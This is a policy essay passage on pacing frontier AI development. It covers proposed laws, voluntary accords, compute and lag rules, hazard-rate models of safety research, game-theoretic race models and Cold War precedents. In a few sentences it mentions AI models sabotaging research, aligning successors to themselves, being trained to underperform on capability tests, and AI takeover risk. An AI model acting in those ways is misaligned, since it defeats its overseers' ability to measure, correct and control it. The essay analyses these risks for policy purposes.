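In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation. Its five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The government could also block risky training.

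Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Most supporters of a halt already believe this, so his position is closer to theirs than his language suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and hardly argues for it. Much of Amodei's case depends on that assertion, because the fear of authoritarian states gives a democracy a reason to build advanced AI first only if somebody can build it safely.

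The speed limit is the most concrete part of the outline. By law, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a trial version lasting 14 days. It is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

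In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the 14 days hardly deserve comment. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour, and he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of models separate the start of self-improvement from extremely dangerous capabilities. Six waits of 14 days would then total 84 days, while six of the proposed legal length would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the time Amodei says he wants. Both totals exaggerate the delay, because human researchers and older models would keep working during each wait.

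### A voluntary accord and a limit on capability

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term he now uses for AI) together with leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors make sure any problems get fixed.

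These promises concern how carefully companies work, and none of the four layers limits how fast they go. The accord creates no legal duties, although it leaves room for later legislation. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes how Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. The outside auditor is the useful part for anyone who wants to be able to slow down later, because a limit on speed would need someone inside the companies to check it.

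On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and raise that limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Like the conditional ban in the Statement on Superintelligence, OpenAI's limit would stay in place until somebody made the case for raising it, whereas Amodei's waiting period would end on its own.

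Such a limit needs a measure of capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. It can be read as the number of equally likely next words the model is in effect choosing between, so a lower score means better prediction. Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's scores and offered to work with OpenAI, but he objected to the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program or another model rewards its successes. Such training can make a model far better at hacking or research while barely changing its ability to predict text. A company could then stay within the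 limit and still produce the systems that the limit was meant to delay.

Kaplan's objection is strong against limits based on perplexity but weaker against limits in general, since a regulator could combine several tests. But all such limits depend on testing, and a company that wanted to advance could train its models to do badly on the tests.

### Four rules for American laboratories

The AI Futures Project, which produced Plan A, answered the employees' letter in about a week. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four rules that the US government could impose on its own companies without waiting for China.

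The simplest plan is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve outside customers. Companies might stockpile training data beforehand, and engineers would still find cheaper ways to run models, but nobody could train a new frontier model. The team sees the pause as a stopgap.

Compute floors would let training resume on a small scale. In the team's example, companies must spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. A regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because most projects involve both. The team would therefore require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would then pay the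 full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But companies may keep their best methods out of any research they have to publish, which would make the safety work less relevant to their real systems.

Under a lag, companies could use only older models for AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's waiting period is a much shorter version of this rule. A lag has the most effect when AI is improving fastest, so someone who doubts that recursive self-improvement will speed up AI progress much can accept the rule, expecting it to change little. A lag also delays when a misaligned model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its goals.

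In the long run, the team prefers a cap on risk. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below, say, 1 percent a month. In the example behind this figure, full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover, and the cap lowers that to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. The team calls the threshold "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation regulators allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

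A risk cap rewards safety directly. If a company catches its newest model trying to align the next one to itself, slowing down is a poor substitute for withdrawing the model. Under a cap, withdrawing it would lower the company's assessed risk. But the assessments would depend on people's judgment. Companies would press assessors for lower risk estimates, and a government could use a harsh assessment to punish a company it disliked. Floors on compute apply equally to everyone, which makes both kinds of abuse easier to spot.

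Everyone on the team would pace aggressively once AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone they call the Automated Coder. Their median forecasts for it range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to pace aggressively today, but all support a moderate trial. A government that plans to wait for the milestone might change its mind when it arrives, or recognise it only after companies have passed more dangerous ones.

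The team estimates that the United States could slow down alone for about a year at most before China caught up. Pacing would be reversible, because the United States could speed up again if China seemed about to catch up. The delay might also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to use for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

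### What a year of safety research could buy

Whether a year is enough depends on how much danger safety research removes, and Gan models what follows when that amount is unknown. The model begins at the Automated Coder and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A regulator promises in advance to cap the danger in any month and to delay no level of capability by more than 12 months compared with full speed. The 12-month limit represents the lead over a rival.

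Gan measures danger as a hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per month, given that none has happened yet. Because it is a rate, it can be greater than 1. Without any safety research, operating the final model carries a hazard of 2.82 a month, which would make catastrophe about 94 percent likely within a month. The ceiling for three companies together is 0.0492 a month, or a monthly chance of a little under 5 percent. To meet it, safety research has to reduce the hazard about 57-fold.

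Protection builds up by repeated halving, so the time required depends on the logarithm of that number. If all compute goes to safety research, the logarithm of the protection grows by 0.236 a month at the productivity Gan fits to the AI Futures Project's judgments. The minimum time is then

ln(2.82 / 0.0492) / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

This amounts to about 5.8 halvings at slightly over 2.9 months each. Reordering the work cannot shorten this time, and any compute the laboratory uses for customers or new models adds to it.

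Development may last up to 30 months, which is the 18 months it would take at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. The minimum of 17.2 months fits within that limit. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum doubles to more than 34 months, and the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule. To keep both, research must be at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

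Besides calculating when the promises are impossible to keep, Gan looks for a plan that would keep them. In this plan, the laboratory spends the first 12 months on safety research alone. Its compute quadruples in that time, so development that would have used half the laboratory's compute at full speed then needs only an eighth, and the rest goes to safety. The plan works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value. At the full assumed value, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 2 percent under the plan, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If productivity is only 69 percent of that value, the chance under the plan is 8 percent.

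Under this plan, customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the value of five years of service, which is small only because service after the thirtieth month is worth so much more. It is hard to see how a private company would survive this, and Gan's model leaves this problem out by assuming that compute keeps growing at the same rate whatever the laboratory earns. If better evidence assured the regulator that productivity was no lower than the assumed value, 7.5 months of safety work at the start would be enough. Customers would be served for the rest of the period and lose 4.1 percent of five years' value, and at the assumed productivity the risk would again be 8 percent.

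The algebra is exact, but the important inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent, the three companies, the year of permitted delay and the estimate that regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan derived the productivity of safety research by treating that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. Other figures are illustrative, such as the assumption that safety research moves 2.7 times as fast with 20 times its usual share of compute.

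Many people would assume a lower starting risk. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk doesn't change the minimum productivity, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. But it weakens the case for the sacrifice, since customers would give up just as much to remove a smaller danger.

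### Why an early month is worth more

Gan also calculates the value of one extra month of delay at different points. Let A be all the hazard still to come, m the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and w the hazard of spending that month with the current model in operation. The value of the month is approximately

m × A − w

At the Automated Coder, with the usual small share of compute going to safety, the value of a one-month pause is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 72 percent. The value then declines, and from about month 16 a pause does more harm than good. Later pauses are worth less because fewer models remain to benefit from the knowledge gained, and because the model running during the pause is dangerous rather than fairly safe. Gan's pauses leave the newest model running, however, and a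 laboratory that also switched it off would avoid much of the harm of a late pause.

The AI Futures Project would rather save most of the delay for later, when more capable models can help with alignment, and Bostrom favours a late pause for a similar reason. Gan tests this idea and finds that starting at once is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period. If half of what researchers learn also becomes obsolete, the best start for a 12-month pause moves to the tenth month, but waiting lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 percent. Starting too early therefore seems to be a small mistake compared with starting too late.

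"Early" here means soon after AI has automated software engineering. The result does not support a pause in 2023. If Amodei is right about the models of that time, m was close to zero, and a month of delay would have provided almost no protection.

The same formula shows that slowing down can backfire if safety research achieves nothing, because a slower laboratory then spends longer with dangerous models. Gan sets the pause, the floors and the lag so that each uses up a year of lead at the assumed productivity. For the lag, this means using models 21 months old. The table shows the results if the research then turns out to be worthless.

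| Rule | The AI Futures Project's example | What inspectors must check | Gan's result if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That nobody is training or improving models | Risk falls 4.7 points if the pause comes at the start |
| Compute floors | 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety | How companies divide their compute | Risk rises 5.4 points |
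| Lag on research models | Nine months | Which models do AI research | Risk rises 16.8 points |
| Monthly risk cap | 1 percent per company | The danger itself | The final model can never meet the cap |

The pause brings a small improvement because compute keeps growing while the laboratory waits, so the laboratory then spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels. Gan assumes that rushing through them adds no danger of its own. If it does, as Kokotajlo fears, the improvement could easily become a loss.

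The cap is the only one of the four rules that lengthens the delay when safety research goes badly. The other three let development continue on schedule however little researchers have learned. If safety research were half as productive as assumed, a cap would use up 25 months of lead, about twice what the United States is thought to have. A government with a cap would then have to choose between breaking its promise about safety and letting a rival catch up.

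### Who should set the pace

The people asking for a slower AI race are also competing in it. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei said so. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. OpenAI was in a similarly awkward position. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Basu reported that Altman postponed OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but that it was also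 seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

None of this proves bad faith. A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as a prisoner's dilemma. A better test is what a company does when restraint would do it little harm. On that test, Anthropic's embedded evaluators count in its favour, as does OpenAI's decision to halt part of its model training after the Hugging Face attack. The 14-day wait counts for less, because investors do not seem to have expected it to hurt Anthropic. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8 percent on the news, although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

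Sacks made a more serious charge when he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Amodei's September essay gives the charge some support, because it promises that coordination would let companies slow down without sacrificing their commercial advantage. That promise makes the plan acceptable to the leading companies, but a smaller competitor would object to it because everyone would slow down and the leaders would stay ahead.

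The charge of self-protection fits some rules better than others. Large companies can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones. But a capability limit binds the leader first and lets others catch up, and a lag on research models most hurts the company with the best new model. The speed limit is therefore the hardest measure in Amodei's outline to explain as self-protection, and a longer speed limit would be even harder to explain that way.

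Karpf's own objection is about enforcement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have influence because the government can severely penalize a bank that ignores them. Evaluators invited in by a company have no such backing, and the White House accord does not provide any.

Penalties require a government to impose them, and the American government's record in 2026 is not reassuring. Fortune (2026) reported that in the two months before the employees' letter, the Trump administration restricted some frontier models and selectively released others, with few rules and little transparency. As a result, two of Anthropic's models were unavailable for several weeks. IFP argues that only elected leaders have the legitimacy to direct a slowdown, but it also finds that the United States lacks the institutions to manage one. The AI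 Futures Project's proposed sequence partly addresses this problem. The government would begin with simple compute rules, which leave officials little room for favouritism, and would move to a risk cap only once independent assessors had shown they could do the job. The drawback is that the early rules would stay on schedule even if safety research were failing.

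## What models of a race predict when one side stops

A government can make its own companies slow down but can't make a rival state do the same, so anyone thinking of stopping has to guess what the other side will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which beliefs about a rival make stopping sensible, though it can't predict what the rival will do. Much of the disagreement between supporters of a halt and supporters of a race is about which of two simple games the countries are playing.

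### Two games that look alike

Suppose that countries A and B each decide whether to race or hold back. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. One possibility is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The other is a trust game:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
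| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 1, although each would get 10 if both held back. Promises don't help, because each country would break its promise even if it were sure the other would keep its own. In the trust game, a country that expects its rival to hold back wants to hold back too, and races only to protect itself. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable.

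The numbers in the trust game come from Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*. The prisoner's dilemma differs only in the payoff for racing alone, which is 12 instead of 2. With a payoff of 2, holding back is the better choice for A if it thinks there is more than about an 11 percent chance that B will hold back. That threshold rises to 33 percent if the payoff is 8, and to 67 percent if it is 9.5. Above 10, racing is the better choice even if A is certain that B will hold back. Katzke and Futerman's argument that inspections need not be perfect therefore depends on the payoff for racing alone being low.

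They give three reasons why it would. If superintelligence were expected to give a decisive advantage, a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. And the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. These are good reasons for caution, but a leader who expected to keep control and to finish before anyone attacked could reject them all.

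People who want democracies to stay ahead usually assume the race is a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from August 2026, disputes this assumption and says it underlies the common argument that if we don't build it, they will. Supporters of a negotiated halt tend to assume a trust game, although a treaty with strong enough penalties could also work in a prisoner's dilemma. Supporters of a joint project or open weights can accept that today's race is a prisoner's dilemma, because their plans would change it. A joint project would leave fewer players, and open weights would reduce what the winner gains.

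*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that choose at the same time whether to accelerate, and exactly one of them gets AGI. If both think the benefit of being first exceeds the added risk, both accelerate. If they think the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative risks to the game could make cooperation possible.

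### Trading safety for speed

The formal study of AI races began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which appeared in a journal in 2016. Each team in the model has a level of ability and chooses how much safety to keep, from none (0) to complete (1). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Enmity measures how much teams mind losing to each other. At the maximum enmity of 1, teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

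In one case, two teams have maximum enmity, and ability varies over a range twice as wide as the advantage a team could gain by dropping all precautions. If neither team knows either team's ability, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own ability, and 42 percent if each also knows the other's.

Information can increase the danger here because a team that has it can see when cutting corners would help it win. A team that knows nothing about anyone's ability, including its own, can't tell whether taking a risk would change the result, and if it was going to win anyway, the risk only adds danger. When everyone's ability is public, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions. Halving the enmity in this example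 cuts the risk from 42 to 23 percent. But when enmity is low and ability matters little, teams that know everyone's ability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

The model can't show what happens when one side stops, because every team in it keeps going.

### How far a race goes when stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies advance at the same speed until each chooses to stop, and a company that stops cannot restart. A company earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The risk of a disaster depends on the more advanced company's technology, generally grows as that technology improves, and disappears once both companies have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

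At every moment, a company compares the percentage increase in profits from a little more progress with the added chance of disaster. It wants to stop when the chance of disaster is greater. To find the upper limit on the race, Fudenberg and Koh imagine a company that always believes, wrongly, that its rival is about to stop. This company overestimates the value of continuing because it expects to pull ahead, but its rival keeps level. The race can't go past the point where even this company would stop. If one company stops there, the other sees it and no longer gains by going on, so either can stop without being left behind.

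In the model, a company with a competitor goes at least as far before stopping as a monopolist would, because a stronger rival is assumed never to make the company's own progress less valuable.

In one of the paper's examples, the companies compete for market share. With one set of illustrative figures, the chance of disaster before the race ends is 44 percent at the lower limit and 78 percent at the upper limit. If the companies split the market evenly regardless of what they built, the limits would coincide and the chance would be 22 percent. Competition for customers can therefore lead even companies that observe each other perfectly to stop very late. The companies also count only their own lost profits, and would stop sooner if they also considered harm to others.

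### Slow news and endless races

If a company takes time to learn that its rival has stopped, the rival is at a disadvantage for stopping first, because the company keeps improving its AI and the danger continues until it finds out. When the delay is long enough, a company that expects its rival to keep racing does better by racing too. If both companies expect this, neither ever stops, and disaster is certain to happen eventually. Slow detection doesn't make this outcome inevitable, since both companies would still stop if each expected the other to.

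For a simple case in which the danger no longer grows, Fudenberg and Koh derive the point at which this happens. Stopping first pays if the average delay is shorter than

(λ − α + β) / (r × α)

where λ is the rate of disaster, α is how fast a company's own progress raises its profits, β is how fast its rival's progress lowers them, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future. With the paper's figures (λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1), the limit is 15 units of time. That is remarkably long, since disaster would strike after one unit on average. At the limit, the rival has only about a 6 percent chance of hearing the news before disaster. A company would still take that chance because a joint stop is worth 10 in this example, while an endless race is worth only about 1.2. Less patient companies would need faster news. If they discounted the future three times as heavily, the limit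 would fall to 5 units.

Even when news travels quickly, each company would rather stop second and keep a small lead. The race then overshoots its upper limit, but only by an amount roughly proportional to the delay in news.

### How much trust a mutual stop needs

Companies may also fear that a rival will never stop, whatever they do. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival a "crazy type", though a government that doesn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. In the same example, with an average delay of two units, the outcome depends on how likely each company thinks it is that the other is rational:

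- Below about 9 percent, nobody ever stops.
- Between about 9 and 17 percent, two rational companies may both stop at once, or neither may ever stop. Nobody will stop first without expecting the other to stop too.
- Above about 17 percent, stopping first can pay. At 30 percent, two rational companies race forever at most a quarter of the time.

These thresholds are low because a joint stop is so much better than a race. The exact figures matter less than the general pattern and the unexpected finding that more transparency can prevent a stop. Suppose each company thinks there is an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. If news takes three units of time to arrive, both can stop on a date that each expects the other to keep. If it takes one unit, neither ever stops. If it takes half a unit, stopping becomes possible again.

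In the middle case, each company would learn of the other's stop soon enough that it loses little by waiting. Each prefers to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. When news travels faster still, a company can stop first without losing much, because a rational rival will soon notice and follow. If a treaty's inspections improved gradually, there might therefore be a period in which the improvements made a joint stop harder. It seems safer to have effective inspections in place before both sides are due to stop.

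### When racers can slow down and start again

Fudenberg and Koh's follow-up, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), lets companies choose their speed and resume after a pause. Safety work advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the AI frontier is ahead of it. If the danger is low, permanent joint pacing is unstable because each company gains by breaking away. If it is intermediate, racing and pacing can each be stable. If it is high, pacing is stable and always racing is not.

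In the paper's example of the intermediate case, a leader slows to the pace of safety work until its rival catches up. If the rival would keep racing regardless, slowing down leaves the leader about 1.5 percent worse off than racing from the start, so it won't slow down. But if the rival would also slow down once the two were level, the leader's slowdown would lead to lasting safety. Either way, the leader gives up its lead by slowing down, which may be unacceptable to a government that wants its country to stay ahead, even if the rival can be trusted.

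A leader already far ahead of safety work may keep racing anyway, because it would face a long, dangerous wait for safety to catch up. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain.

If rivals see a model only when it is released, a company can also keep new models internal, speed up unnoticed and build a lead before they respond. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing may then survive only if the delay before rivals see a new model is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy. This is another reason for the arrangement Anthropic has accepted, provided that rivals learn what the evaluators see. It is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information can be dangerous, because the teams in their model learn how close a rival is, not whether it is keeping to an agreed pace.

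### When the leader pauses and the laggard races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. Four things determine what the states do:

- the capability gap between them
- the winner's advantage, which ranges from nothing to everything
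- the cost of losing control, measured against the value of winning safely
- uncertainty about the technology, which gives the weaker state more of a chance

In one model of a race between two states, a state that races develops AI faster, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both. A state that pauses adds no such risk and can still win. Pausing in this model is closer to developing AI with perfect care than to actually halting, so it looks more attractive than a real halt would.

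The combinations produce four "worlds". The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-take-all contest with low uncertainty. A cost of 2 means catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The last column assumes that the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| World | What the states do | Cost of losing control, states level | Cost of losing control, clear leader |
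|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 |
| Trust | Each pauses only if the other does | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Subversion | Leader pauses, laggard races | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion matters most for a unilateral slowdown. The leader is so likely to win that it would rather not risk a catastrophe. The laggard will probably lose if it is careful, so it takes the risk. Racing against a leader that has paused raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

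Pausing can still be the leader's best choice, though supporters of a race might take this result as proof that it never is. If the leader pauses, the total chance of catastrophe falls from 15 percent, when both race, to just under 6 percent, because the careful state still usually wins. The leader's own chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 percent. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse a catastrophe would be than a rival's victory, and the leader does best by pausing when the harm from a catastrophe is set between 1.4 and 3.6.

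The 15 percent figure is Roussel and colleagues' judgment, based on surveys in which, for example, between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The surveys didn't cover how much riskier a race would be than a pause. In the model, the figure sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it. If the risk were 30 percent, evenly matched states would agree to a joint pause at a cost of only 0.6, but neither would pause alone until the cost reached about 21. At a risk of 5 percent, those costs would be 2.9 and 5.2. A more dangerous race makes agreement easier and stopping alone harder, but only because the model assumes that extra risk always brings extra speed.

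Roussel and colleagues write that states are most tempted to race when they are level. Their formulas show this for the leader, but a laggard becomes harder to satisfy with a pause as it falls further behind. A joint pause is therefore easiest to agree on when the states are exactly level. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, reach the same conclusion by imagining a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with a huge head start might run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

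The paper also argues that states increasingly fear losing control, and cites open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government safety institutes. Most of this evidence is American or British, so it gives little indication of what the Chinese government would do, and a joint pause requires China's participation too.

### What the models leave out

Most of these models have two players. Armstrong and colleagues allow more. In their example where teams know nothing about anyone's ability, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60 percent. Gan (2026) models three companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* and finds that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partially.

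Roussel and colleagues let states choose only between racing and pausing, though they suspect that continuing with more safety work would sometimes be best. They also treat each state as a single decision-maker. But an American president faces an election within four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer long-term policy. A rival must also consider whether the next president would keep the agreement, so even a sincere government can look like one that might never stop.

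None of these race models includes theft. Katzke and Futerman warn that spies could copy a leader's AI model and close much of the gap cheaply. In the race models, a laggard advances through its own efforts, so the leader's pause never slows it. A pause might slow a laggard that relied on copying the leader.

Mistaken beliefs could do even more damage. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states agree on how bad losing control would be. If one of two evenly matched states rates it at 10 and the other at 1, the paper's formulas imply that the more worried state pauses while the other races, finishing first 82 percent of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then about 12 percent, hardly lower than if both had raced.

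People may also take risks that a rational player would refuse. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants often chose the unsafe option even when the private risk was highest, at 0.9. A laboratory game is very different from government decision-making, but the result gives reason not to assume that fear of disaster will stop a race.

### Facts that would show which model applies

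Public statements are weak evidence of whether AI developers are in a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. He replied, "I think so," according to Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*. Someone in a trust game would give that answer, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to, since he would gain if the others believed him and stopped.

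A rival's response to good evidence that the other side had stopped would be more revealing. Slowing down would suggest a trust game. If the rival kept racing, it might be in a prisoner's dilemma, or it might be the laggard in Subversion. To tell the last two cases apart, an observer would need to know whether the leader also gained by racing. If the rival kept racing because it doubted the evidence, its choice would reveal very little about its preferences.

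A country's response to inspection is also evidence of its intentions. A country in a trust game benefits when others can confirm its restraint, so it should be willing to open its data centres to inspectors. Refusal is harder to interpret, because a country may refuse in order to protect military secrets. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the largest training centres separate from the computers that run military AI. If a country did this and still refused inspection, its refusal would be much stronger evidence that it intended to cheat.

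The harm from slow detection depends on how much progress a developer can make before its rivals find out. A two-month delay may do little harm while models improve slowly. But if AI systems come to do most AI research, a developer could use those two months to gain a lead that nobody can close.

The prediction also depends on whether the danger ends when training does. *Racing to Ruin* mostly assumes that it does, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were already running. If existing models remain dangerous, companies stop when the danger is growing fast, whatever its current level. Fudenberg and Koh show that a uniformly higher level of danger would then prolong the race, because companies that may soon lose everything have less reason to protect their future profits.

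## How rivals have responded when one side held back

Few governments or companies are known to have held back without a binding agreement. The best evidence comes from two Cold War cases, because memoirs and defectors later revealed what the rival was doing. These cases only partly support the claim that rivals exploit restraint, though people often cite both as proof of it. The AI cases are recent, and in most of them nobody gave up much.

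### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defensive work such as vaccines. He asked for nothing in return. Three months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things make.

The United States gave up little by renouncing biological weapons in 1969. Officials who reviewed the programme that year doubted that the weapons had much military use, and the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that an American programme would encourage poorer countries to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The army destroyed its stocks by 1973. A Senate committee found in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the order to destroy it, but the policy has lasted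 for 57 years.

At first the Soviet Union seemed to follow. Its negotiators had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 they accepted a separate treaty on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile the weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

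Meanwhile Soviet leaders were expanding their own biological weapons programme, which dated from the 1920s. After scientists persuaded them that the country was falling behind in genetics, the leaders set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that secretly developed weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

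Soviet officials knew that Nixon had publicly renounced biological weapons in 1969, but they couldn't check whether he meant it. The renunciation was genuine, yet Ken Alibek, who was near the top of the Soviet programme, recalls in his memoir, *Biohazard*, believing that the Americans had a secret programme too. He believed this until December 1991, 22 years after the announcement, when he toured the former American sites and found nothing.

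The Soviet biological weapons programme grew after the Americans stopped theirs, but not necessarily because they stopped. If the American programme had continued, Soviet leaders would have had the same worries about genetics and one more reason to expand. The case is also a poor guide to what an AI company would lose by holding back. Nixon gave up a weapon that his advisers thought nearly useless, while a frontier developer that stops training gives up its main source of future income. The verification problem is more similar, because from outside, a vaccine laboratory looks much like a weapons laboratory, and a data centre that serves customers looks much like one that trains models.

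### Thirty-four months without nuclear tests

The nuclear test moratorium began with a Soviet offer on 31 March 1958 to stop testing if the West did too. The Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests, and the United States and Britain, which were about to start their own, dismissed the offer as propaganda. They exploded dozens of weapons over the next six months, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 30 September.

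By then President Eisenhower had made his own offer to suspend US tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped testing. The suspension would begin on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. The Soviet Union carried out two more tests in the first days of November and then stopped. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union exploded no more nuclear weapons for almost 34 months.

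Each side could detect large explosions in the atmosphere from far away, but small underground ones were hard to tell from earthquakes. Neither side could reliably see whether the other was preparing to resume testing. It was also unclear what counted as a test, and the United States made some use of this. From 1960 the Los Alamos laboratory secretly carried out about 35 experiments that released almost no nuclear energy. Officials decided that these were compatible with the moratorium.

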